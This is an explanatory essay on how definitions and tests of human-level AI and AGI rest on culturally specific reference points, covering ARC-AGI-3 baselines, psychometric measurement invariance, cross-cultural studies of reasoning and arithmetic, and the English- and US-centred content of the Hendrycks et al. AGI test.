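# Culturally specific reference points in definitions of human-level and transformative AI

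## What is being compared when an AI system is called human-level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to Mark Gubrud, who applied it in 1997 to systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any kind of operation, and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. "Human-level AI" is a looser term for much the same thing, and people also use it for AI that matches humans at a single skill, such as chess or reading X-rays. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, as AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

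The terms of the comparison are in dispute. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) compare several companies' definitions in *Pathways to AGI*. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that "humans" in either definition could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over all humanity. These readings can set very different standards. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Finnish into Swahili at all, so a program that does it badly outperforms the average person but is no substitute for the few people who do it for a living.

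The dispute over what counts as AGI has continued even as AI systems have come close to perfect scores on many of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, wrote the same month that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models.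 Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, withholds the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. Better test results would not settle their disagreement, because they apply different standards.

### The four parts of a human-level claim

The reference point of a human-level claim has four parts: the people the AI system is compared with (the reference population), the tasks, the conditions under which the people and the system worked, and the result that counts as a pass (the cut-off). Anyone who wants to check the claim needs to know all four.

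The games in ARC-AGI-3 run on a grid of coloured cells, and players get no instructions, so they must work out the controls and the winning conditions by trial. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs on first meeting a game. A system beats the benchmark when it matches human efficiency on average across the private games. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, wrote on the forum Hacker News in March 2026 that the Foundation had tested about 500 people in San Francisco, many of them unemployed or under-employed. The Foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people saw each game.

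Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a much broader test, covering ten cognitive faculties from perception to social cognition. They would give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They describe two levels a system might reach, the sample's median on all ten faculties or its 99th percentile on all ten.

| | OpenAI's charter | *ARC-AGI-3* | Burnell and colleagues |
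|---|---|---|---|
| Reference population | "Humans" | About 500 paid testers in San Francisco | Representative adults with upper secondary education |
| Tasks | Most economically valuable work | New puzzle games | Tests of ten cognitive faculties |
| Conditions | Not stated | No instructions; only moves count | Same instructions, answer format and tools for both sides |
| Cut-off | "Outperform" | Human action efficiency, averaged over private games | Sample median or 99th percentile, on all ten |

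Test conditions alone can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same games, using different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a game. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. News coverage then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, including in its own earlier coverage, to 62.7% against 7.8%, since both scores come from the standard harness. It is less clear which of Astra's two runs compares more fairly with human performance. The human testers kept their memories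 between moves, which is one reason to prefer the adapter run.

The human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks) also changed. In March, Chollet described it as the second-best action count for each game. By September, ARC Prize was comparing Astra with the median tested human, and found that Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels. The second-best player in a group of ten sets a stricter standard than the median player. Astra may well meet both standards, but the 96% figure applies only to the median.

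*HumanVQA* (November 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images, 49 of which included a human baseline. Only one of the 49 stated the resolution of the participants' screens, and only one stated how long they had to answer. Readers of the other 48 cannot tell whether the model was compared with people who had five seconds for each picture or five minutes.

### A place in a group, or a record of what was done

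A norm-referenced score gives a test taker's position within a group of people, such as a percentile, while a criterion-referenced score measures what the test taker did, regardless of who else can do it.

The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referencing in 1963. He had tested trainee bomber crews during the Second World War, when ranking them was good enough because the air force wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places. He later worked on teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the maximum, which meant that ranks conveyed almost nothing. James Popham, an education researcher, tells this history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) and uses a spelling test to illustrate the difference between criterion-referencing and ranking. A pupil who can spell 90% of a list of 250 hard words has a criterion-referenced result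 of 90%, but could be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Popham also insists that "criterion-referenced" describes how results are interpreted, never the test itself, since a school district can use the same set of papers both to measure what pupils can do and to rank them.

AI developers report both criterion-referenced and norm-referenced results. Astra's 98% on FrontierMath is criterion-referenced. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mentions a norm-referenced result, GPT-4's top-decile score on a simulated bar exam, which depends on who else took the exam.

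Criterion-referencing removes the dependence on a comparison group, but somebody still had to pick the 250 words, and they are hard for children who are learning to write English. Criterion-referencing also cannot show by itself that a system is human-level, because someone has to find out how people do on a set of problems before a score of 98% can be called above or below human level. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that criterion-referenced scales for different abilities have no common unit, so the number of digits a person can hold in memory does not convert into a level of metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

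Whether a norm-referenced test rates an AI system as human-level can depend on which group of people it is compared with. Suppose a system scores 560 on a test. In country A, people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so the system is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 73rd percentile. Country B has the same distribution except that the mean is 450, which puts the system 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 86th percentile. If "human-level" requires reaching the 80th percentile, the same test answers qualify the system in B but not in A.

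The 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the pass mark is 584 in A and 534 in B. The two countries would disagree only about systems that score between those marks. A system with 700 points is at about the 98th percentile in A and the 99th in B, so it passes in both. This supports the view that the choice of population is a harmless convention, at least for systems that improve fast. A system that gained 25 points a month would cross the disputed range in two months. But a rule with a threshold matters mainly when a system is near the threshold, and two months is a long time if the rule decides whether a company may release a product.

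A country with a lower average score can still have a higher pass mark. If scores in country B had a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100, the pass mark there would be 618, above country A's 584. The system's score of 560 would put it at about the 71st percentile in B, and it would fail in both countries. These comparisons also assume that a score of 560 represents the same ability in A and B. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and test designers cannot take it for granted.

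### Content, sample and values

Countries A and B differ only in who took the test, which shows how a reference point can be culturally specific through its sample. It can also be culturally specific through its content (what the test asks) and its values (which abilities count).

The ARC-AGI-3 team excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the culturally specific content, but probably not all of it. A player who sees a screen of coloured cells and assumes that there is a level to finish, and that an undo button will take back a mistake, has learned to expect these things, most likely from other video games. Romero and colleagues write that attempts at "culture-free" test formats in general have basically failed. How much the remaining familiarity helps in ARC-AGI-3 is an empirical question that cannot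 be settled with testers from a single city.

In the standard work on samples, *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) observed that behavioural scientists routinely make claims about human beings in general from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which they named WEIRD. Their review of the comparative evidence found substantial variation between populations, so there are no obvious grounds for generalizing from one population to the species. According to Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), the participants were disproportionately American undergraduates, and where good cross-cultural research existed, WEIRD people tended to be outliers on traits that included visual perception, fairness and cooperation. The differences in visual perception are a problem for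 AI benchmarks built from images.

Some of the variation may come from the experiments. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the imbalance in recruitment does harm, but suggested that people in different societies play economic games differently because they understand the situation differently, rather than because of deep psychological differences. Similarly, if testers in another country scored lower on a puzzle used to set a human baseline, they might have less of the ability in question, or they might have understood the task differently. A researcher could not tell which just by adding more countries to the sample.

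Chollet contrasts the "regular folks" in the ARC-AGI-3 sample with the PhD holders whom many benchmark builders use. The sample does look less selective in education and income, but geographically it is as WEIRD as a sample can be.

Values are harder to spot because they are often part of a technical choice. A player of ARC-AGI-3 could try to minimise time, computing power, data or risk. The Foundation uses the number of moves to stand for all of these, which it calls an "opinionated decision". Reasoning between moves isn't counted, so a player who thinks for an hour and moves once does better than one who finds the same answer in a minute by trying things out. People in some workshops or kitchens might rank the two the other way round.

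The definition of AGI has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could perform, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. The newest definition therefore leaves out a car mechanic's skill, which the original included, as well as unpaid computer work, such as helping a parent fill in a form, however much intelligence it takes.

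Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Even if an unbiased sample of the world's adults took an American bar examination, their scores would be a very poor measure of their reasoning.

### Definitions with money attached

Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", but the label still matters because companies have tied money to it. Willison (2026) traces one case in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI began in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and the only public definition was the charter's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Documents that came to light in December 2024 contained a more concrete test, which required systems able to generate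 about $100 billion in profits and made no comparison with people. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. On April 27, 2026 they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technical progress, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

Commercial motives may explain that ending just as well as any problem with the definition could. Still, the two companies had a great deal of money at stake, and they added to the charter's comparison with humans, first a profit figure and then a panel of judges.

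Companies' safety policies and legislation also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a policy, contract or law requires action. Developers testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons often compare its score with that of human experts. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, developers should state how many people took part, what resources those people had and how long they spent, and should justify using the comparison to judge the model's level of risk.

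## When a test measures the same ability in two cultures

Psychometricians (statisticians who work on mental tests) define measurement invariance, which the comparison of countries A and B took for granted, as a statement about probabilities. Let X be a person's score, θ the person's ability, and G the group the person belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every score x, every level of ability and every group,

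P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ)

On a perfectly invariant test, once a researcher knows someone's ability, knowing their group does not improve the prediction of their score. Groups may still differ in average ability, so country B's average score could be 50 points below country A's on such a test. But researchers cannot observe ability (θ) directly. They infer it from answers to questions, and the questions may be harder in one country than in the other.

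### Biased questions and real differences

The simplest model of a test answer comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

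Suppose a test includes a question about interest on a bank loan. Its difficulty is 0 in country A, where most adults have borrowed from a bank, and 1 in country B, where few have and the unfamiliar setting makes it harder. Someone with ability θ = 1 would have a 73% chance of answering correctly in country A and a 50% chance in country B. This is called differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another at equal ability.

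A real difference in ability can produce the same figures. If the question has difficulty 0 in both countries, but the person in A has an ability of 1 and the person in B has an ability of 0, the chances are again 73% and 50%. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare people from A and B who did equally well on the rest of the test. If the matched people from B still do worse on the loan question, the question is probably biased. If they do equally well, the gap reflects something that the whole test measures.

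A modest number of biased questions can matter. Suppose ten of a test's forty questions have this flaw and the other thirty have difficulty 0 everywhere. A person with ability 1 gets 29.2 questions right on average in A and 26.9 in B. A scorer who doesn't know about the flaw will estimate the ability of the person in B as about 0.72 instead of 1.

Matching cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally. If all forty questions were one point harder in B, the answers would look the same as if people in B had one point less ability, because the model uses only the difference between a question's difficulty (b) and a person's ability (θ). Psychometricians address this by assuming that some questions, called anchors, are equally hard for everyone. The answers alone cannot prove that assumption, so it needs support from outside the test.

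### Arithmetic at the market and on paper

Testing the same people in two settings within a few days is one source of outside evidence, since their ability will hardly have changed in between. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) tested four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test based on the same problems. The children answered 98.2% of the 63 market questions correctly, but only 73.7% of the formal word problems and 36.8% of the arithmetic problems given without context. In one example from the study, quoted in *Street math and diglossia* (2017), a child priced three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each by counting "40, 80, 120", but later answered 70 for 40 × 3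 on the formal test. The market questions always came first, so any benefit from practice should have raised the formal scores.

Five children are a very small sample. Four decades later, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, reported on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and on 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. Undercover buyers asked for unusual quantities of two goods and paid with a large note. At least 95% of the Kolkata market children got the amounts right by their second try in each of three transactions, mostly in their heads. Only 32% of them could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard Indian school test.

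The team also tested several ordinary explanations for the gap. Rewards for correct answers had no detectable effect in either group. Putting the working children at ease lowered their stress but did not improve their subtraction. Reading the abstract problems aloud did not close the gap either, so poor reading cannot be the main cause.

Which group looked better at arithmetic depended on the task and on whether the children had paper.

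| Task | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract subtraction and division, asked aloud, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Imaginary purchases, paper allowed (average of five, after one chance to correct) | 76% | 96% |
| Word problem about a shopping trip, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The imaginary purchases come from an earlier round with different children, but the other two rows compare the same two groups. The groups' ranking reverses between those two rows, which would be hard to explain if the tests measured a single arithmetic ability with questions equally hard for both groups. Market settings alone probably don't explain the results either, since the schoolchildren in the middle row handled imaginary purchases very well when they could write things down. Those schoolchildren averaged a full grade more schooling than the market children in that round, so the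 figures cannot isolate the effect of working in a market. This matters little for invariance, because test designers who used the first row as their arithmetic test would still rank the groups in the opposite order from those who used the last.

### Syllogisms and schooling

It is harder to agree on what a wrong answer to a reasoning question means. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The five groups he describes in *The Making of Mind* ranged from illiterate women in remote villages to students at a teachers' school. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager replied that he had seen only a black bear, and that "we always speak only of what we see". People with a year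 or two of schooling gave the expected answer at once.

Luria concluded that the unschooled villagers had not learned to use syllogisms to draw inferences, though they reasoned very well about matters they knew. The villagers with the least contact with modern life almost always refused to answer questions like the one about the bears. But the interviews took place during collectivization, when a peasant might have had good reasons not to vouch for a stranger's claims.

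Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Thought*, found similar answers among the Kpelle of Liberia and looked more closely at the reasoning behind them. An experimenter told a village elder that the town chief gets vexed if Flumo or Yakpalo drinks cane juice, and that Yakpalo is drinking it. The elder said that the chief was not vexed, because Flumo makes trouble when drunk while Yakpalo goes to sleep. This answer is wrong by the rules of the test, but Cole and Scribner show that the elder reasoned validly from what he took to be the facts instead of from the experimenter's premise.

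A series of experiments shows how much work it can take to find a bias in a test. To get a sweet, people had to press a button on one panel of a metal box, which released a marble, and then put the marble into another panel. They had practised each step separately. Only 8% of unschooled Kpelle adults combined the steps without prompting, and many seemed frightened of the apparatus. The researchers then built a version with the same logic from familiar objects. Two matchboxes each held a key, and one of the keys opened a locked box. This time 70% to 80% succeeded.

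Familiarity with the objects could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the familiar version gave away half the answer, since everyone who knows keys knows that they open locks. So the researchers mixed the two versions. People did best when they took a key from a matchbox and dropped it into the strange apparatus, and did as badly as before when they had to get the key out of the apparatus and use it on the lock. The obstacle was therefore the first step with the apparatus, since people had little trouble linking the two steps once they had started.

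Cole and Scribner describe a related result from Senegal, where Patricia Greenfield tested whether Wolof children understood that pouring water into a taller, thinner glass leaves the amount unchanged. Many unschooled children said that the amount had changed because the experimenter had poured it. Far more of them answered correctly when they poured the water themselves, but pouring it themselves made no difference to city schoolchildren who had got it wrong. In the Rasch model, changing who poured the water changed the difficulty b only for the unschooled children.

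The effect of schooling is the most contested part of this work. Cole and Sharp found substantial evidence that school teaches skills that raise scores on tests of intellectual ability, although it makes little difference for some tasks and some groups. Literacy alone does not seem to explain the higher scores. The Vai of Liberia learn their own script outside school, so Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, could study literacy and schooling separately. They found that people who could read the script had some specific skills but no general advantage in reasoning.

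Whether a schooled person's higher score reflects a real difference in ability or biased questions depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well people draw conclusions from premises they cannot check, the bear question is a reasonable test, and Luria's villagers did have less of this ability, or at least used it less readily. If it is meant to measure reasoning in general, the question is unfair to people who insist on evidence. Invariance is relative to a definition of θ, and researchers cannot use statistics to choose that definition.

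### Tests without words

Psychologists had hoped to avoid such problems by leaving out words. In John Raven's Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, the test taker picks the missing piece of each geometric pattern. In 1940 Raymond Cattell published a similar "culture-free" test, which he later gave the more modest name "Culture Fair". These tests need no vocabulary or school knowledge, so they remove the most obvious barriers between countries.

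Puzzles made of geometric shapes still require people to treat a drawing as an abstract shape, and Luria found that not everyone does. Illiterate village women called his geometric figures a plate, a tent or a bracelet. A peasant refused to class two round figures together because one was a coin and the other a moon. Someone who sees the figures this way has to reinterpret them as circles before solving a puzzle about circles.

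The rise in scores over generations was stronger evidence against the idea of a culture-free test. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn assembled results from 14 countries. Young Dutch men who took a version of Raven's test for military service in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those who took it in 1952. The average conscript of 1982 would have scored at roughly the 91st percentile on the 1952 norms. Thirty years is far too short for a genetic change of that size, and gains were typically larger on tests like Raven's than on tests of vocabulary or school arithmetic, which one would expect to depend more on culture.

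Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* recounts how Flynn used Luria's interviews about white bears to argue that people had grown used to reasoning about hypothetical situations. One summary of the idea is that IQ measures how modern a person is. Better nutrition and health may also have contributed to the gain in scores, so some of it could be a real improvement in ability. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested several data sets for invariance between generations and rejected it, so a rise in the underlying abilities cannot account for the whole gain. Comparing two generations of Dutch conscripts was difficult in much the same way as comparing two countries.

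### A general factor in 31 countries

None of this shows that intelligence is a Western invention. Fradera (2018) lists common complaints that the concept is too multifaceted, too dependent on context and too Western, and reports a study that addresses the last. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis, a way of summarising correlations, to extract a general factor, g, from this pattern. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham, who published the study in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2019, reasoned that if g were a product of Western culture, it should be weak or missing in poor countries outside the West.

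Warne gives the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of RIOT IQ, a company that sells an intelligence test. The study covered 97 data sets from 31 countries in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, with 50,103 people. A single general factor, g, appeared at once in 71 data sets. The other 26 first yielded several factors, and in 23 of these the factors were correlated in a way that produced g. In total, g appeared in 94 of the 97 data sets and was about as strong as in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* adds a more recent sample of 217 adults in Ecuador, who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large.

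This is strong evidence because other researchers had collected the data sets for their own purposes, which makes it less likely that anyone chose the tests to produce g. According to Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne also concluded that tests that work well in many cultures are possible in theory. That seems right, since there would be little point in looking for such a test if abilities were organised quite differently in each place.

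The best-known counter-example comes from a village in western Kenya. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a test of 85 children aged 12 to 15 on their knowledge of local herbal medicines. Children who knew more about the herbs did no better on conventional academic tests, and did significantly worse on some. One possible reason is that families who expected a child to stay in the village had the child learn about herbs instead of doing schoolwork. If so, the result reflects what the children had learned more than how well they could learn. The sample is also too small and local to outweigh 94 data sets. But the result suggests that g may look more universal than it is if researchers rarely test the skills that a village itself values.

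Even if g exists everywhere, scores may not be comparable between countries. Suppose people in one country know a test's language poorly, and each of them loses 20 points on each of ten subtests as a result. Subtracting the same number from everyone's scores doesn't change the correlations between subtests. Factor analysis would therefore find the same g as it would without the language problem, even though the country's average on each subtest would be 20 points too low.

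For this reason psychologists usually test invariance in steps. They write a subtest score as τ + λθ plus random error, where θ is ability, λ is the number of points a unit of ability adds, and τ is the score expected at an ability of zero. They check first that the same subtests go together in each group, then that λ is equal across groups, and finally that τ is equal. Comparing averages requires all three, and the language problem in the example changes only τ. Warne and Burningham's finding concerns the first step. In a passage quoted on the annotation service Hypothesis (2019), they write that their study "says nothing about the relative level of general cognitive ability in various societies".

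### How PISA and TIMSS compare countries

The large international school surveys attempt all three steps. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and TIMSS tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades in mathematics and science. PISA prepares its questions in both English and French. It recommends that in each country two translators work independently, a third person reconcile their versions, and outside verifiers check the result. A trial run then shows which questions produce unusual results in which countries. TIMSS starts from English, and independent reviewers check its translations too.

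The surveys then link the scores with models of the same family as Rasch's. Each pupil answers only part of the question pool, and the booklets share some questions so that their results can be linked. Questions carried over from earlier rounds keep the scale constant over time. Since 2015, PISA has also let a question have its own difficulty in a country where it fits badly. In the loan example, b would be 1 in country B and 0 elsewhere, and the person with ability 1 would get the right score in both places. The loan question would then no longer help to compare B with other countries, so enough questions must remain that work the same way everywhere.

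In NeuroMat's *An overview of mathematical literacy in Brazil*, the PISA analyst Esther Carvalhaes credits these technical standards with making scores comparable across countries, and adds that this is "not an easy task". Some statisticians think PISA has claimed too much. Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen argued in 2014 that the Rasch model did not fit the 2006 reading questions, and that some countries' ranks changed a good deal depending on which questions were used. PISA has since adopted a more flexible model. Still, no model can correct for a disadvantage that affects all the questions in a country about equally, such as little practice with timed tests. This probably matters little for large gaps between countries whose pupils are all used to such tests, but it would be a serious problem if the survey included the young street vendors of Recife.

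### Machines as another group

When an AI system takes a human test, "machine" becomes a new group, or value of G, in the definition of invariance. Evidence that a test works the same way for Brazilians and Finns does not establish that it works that way for a language model. Brazilians and Finns have similar bodies, human childhoods and roughly the same memory limits, and test designers can rely on these similarities without stating them. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards is evidence about a person's working memory because it strains that memory. A program that can reread the list may answer perfectly without that strain.

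Some departures from the human pattern are visible in the answers. In the Rasch model, if a test taker gets only one of two questions right, and their difficulties are −2 and 2, the correct answer is about 55 times as likely to be to the easier question, whatever the test taker's ability. Both patterns still have the same total score, so the model gives them the same estimate of ability, θ. If a system repeatedly solves hard questions and fails easy ones, its total still places it somewhere on the human scale, but that position is a poor guide to what it will do next. Psychometricians already compare answers with the expected pattern to find people who guessed or copied. For a language model, a likely cause of a mismatch is that some of the questions and their answers were in its training data, which makes the difficulty b of those questions lower for it than for any honest human candidate.

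David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that language models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, and they extracted a general factor much as one does with people. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one. Either result could arise because models improve at most things together as they get larger and receive more training. Finding a general factor among machines and another among people doesn't make their scores comparable, just as finding g in each of two countries doesn't make the countries' scores comparable, because the existence of a general factor gives no information about τ.

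Researchers can partly test invariance for machines by changing the wording, layout or setting of a question while keeping its logic, as Cole and his colleagues did with the keys and matchboxes. They can then check whether people's and models' scores fall by the same amount. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such effects can be. Researchers still lack a good anchor, a question that everyone has reason to believe is equally hard for a person and for a machine.

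Measurement invariance is necessary when someone uses a score to predict performance on other tasks, or to say that an AI system has reached the level of some group of people. Checking whether a particular task was done correctly doesn't require it. A customer in Recife could check whether a child had priced three coconuts correctly without any theory of arithmetic ability, and a company could check software that prices its stock in the same way.

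## The "well-educated adult" in definitions of AGI

In October 2025, 33 researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a definition of AGI and a test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The test gives a score from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Their website lists scores for only those two models.

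The test follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, which it divides into narrower ones. Most major IQ tests now follow it at least loosely, and one of its main developers, Kevin McGrew, is one of the paper's 33 authors. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities, worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

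Nothing in that list looks particularly American, and the general factor's appearance in 31 non-Western countries suggests that people's abilities are organised in broadly similar ways. But evaluators need actual questions, and the appendices that explain how to award each point are much more culturally specific than the list.

### Where the points come from

Much of the score for general knowledge can come from Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which American secondary-school pupils sit after taking college-level courses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the top mark, 5, often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test takers or better. A 5 in one of four history subjects (European, US, world or art history) earns one point, and a 5 in any two earns both history points. A system can earn all three writing points by scoring 4 out of 6 on the essays of the GRE, an admissions test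 for graduate schools. The culture points are not based on an examination. Their sample questions include who the president of the United States is and which word comes next in "White Christmas". Hendrycks and colleagues label these examples "US-centric".

| Part of the test | Points | A way to earn them all | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | A 5 in any two of AP physics, chemistry and biology | 2 |
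| Social science | 2 | A 5 in any two of five AP subjects | 2 |
| History | 2 | A 5 in any two of four AP subjects | 2 |
| Culture | 2 | Current affairs and popular culture | 1 |
| Writing | 3 | 4 out of 6 on GRE essays | 3 |
| English usage | 3 | Judging English grammar and finding typing errors | 3 |
| Total | 14 | | 13 |

Excluding mathematics, about 14 of the 100 points depend on American examinations, American culture or the English language. This count probably overstates the dependence on American schooling. An AP mark is only one way to earn a point, so evaluators could accept other evidence, and some of the material, such as the current through a resistor, is the same in every country. Someone could also earn both history points without studying US history, by using world history and art history, whose sample questions cover the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes.

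However, many of the remaining 86 points involve English. Four of them are for transcribing speech as accurately as people do on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings from English audiobooks. Hendrycks and colleagues excuse systems from transcribing "very strong accents", but whether an accent seems strong depends on how the listener speaks. The difficulty levels for mathematics come from the SAT, the American school contest MathCounts and AP Calculus, but this matters less because algebra is much the same everywhere.

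Four of the ten reasoning points come from Raven's matrices, the geometric puzzles on which Dutch conscripts improved so much between 1952 and 1982. A system must reach the 90th percentile of "a human population" to get full marks, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which population. The average conscript of 1982 would earn all four points against the norms of 1952, but only two against the norms of 1982.

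Other parts of the test use other groups as the standard. The standard for speed and fluency is the average or typical well-educated adult, and the standard for deduction is a human score of 86% from an earlier benchmark. The "well-educated adult" therefore combines several groups of people, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no total score for any actual person.

### A judge who speaks no English

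A judge in Seoul who speaks only Korean is clearly a well-educated adult with general intelligence, but she would fail nearly every verbal task if she took the test in English. Translating the test would let her recover most of those points, but not the three for knowing English capitalization, punctuation, usage and spelling. Korean has no capital letters, for example, so questions about capitalization have no Korean equivalent. Her maximum score would be 97%, below the level meant to represent a well-educated adult.

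Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and they suggest that future researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures. A Korean edition could test Korean spelling instead. It would also need new answers to some questions, such as whether "most people in the country have heard" a piece of music. Evaluators would then need evidence of the kind that PISA collects to show that 100% on the Korean test means the same as 100% on the English one.

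They also explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the test, rather than anyone with a college degree. This answers part of the objection, because most English-speaking graduates would fall short too. But it doesn't address the case of the judge, who could be as proficient as anyone alive and still lose three points.

*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the 100% threshold could mean either that some AGIs will score 100% or that all of them will. It argues against the second reading with an imaginary machine whose four parts are stupid on their own but intelligent together. The judge is a simpler counterexample. If someone with general intelligence can score at most 97%, a score of 100% can't be necessary for general intelligence.

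Passing all of these tests could still be sufficient for AGI, which would make them useful. Few people would still deny the label to a system that had passed them all. But a sufficient test can only show that AGI has arrived by a certain date. A lower score, such as 57%, doesn't show that AGI has yet to arrive, though people tend to read it that way.

### The points GPT-5 missed

However, the cultural questions made very little difference to GPT-5's score. It missed 43 points, only one of them for culture. It lost ten for long-term memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, four for auditory processing and three for reasoning. A Korean or Nigerian edition of the test would presumably have shown the same weaknesses, since a model that can't remember earlier conversations has that problem in every language.

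The American content raised both models' scores. GPT-5 earned 13 of the 14 points in the table and 44 of the other 86. If evaluators dropped the 14 points and rescaled the rest, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51% and GPT-4's from 27% to 20%. Both models were trained on enormous amounts of English text, so they did best on the most American parts of the test. The concern about cultural bias is therefore that the test makes language models, at least those from American companies, look too close to a well-educated adult.

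Although the point for popular culture is worth a tenth of the points for memory storage, a system at 99% falls short of AGI whichever point it is missing. A system that missed only the popular culture point would not be an AGI by this definition, though it might have been if Indian evaluators had written the questions. Conversely, a system could score 100% while knowing no language except English and nothing about Hindi cinema, and people in Lucknow might reasonably doubt that it matched the well-educated adults they know.

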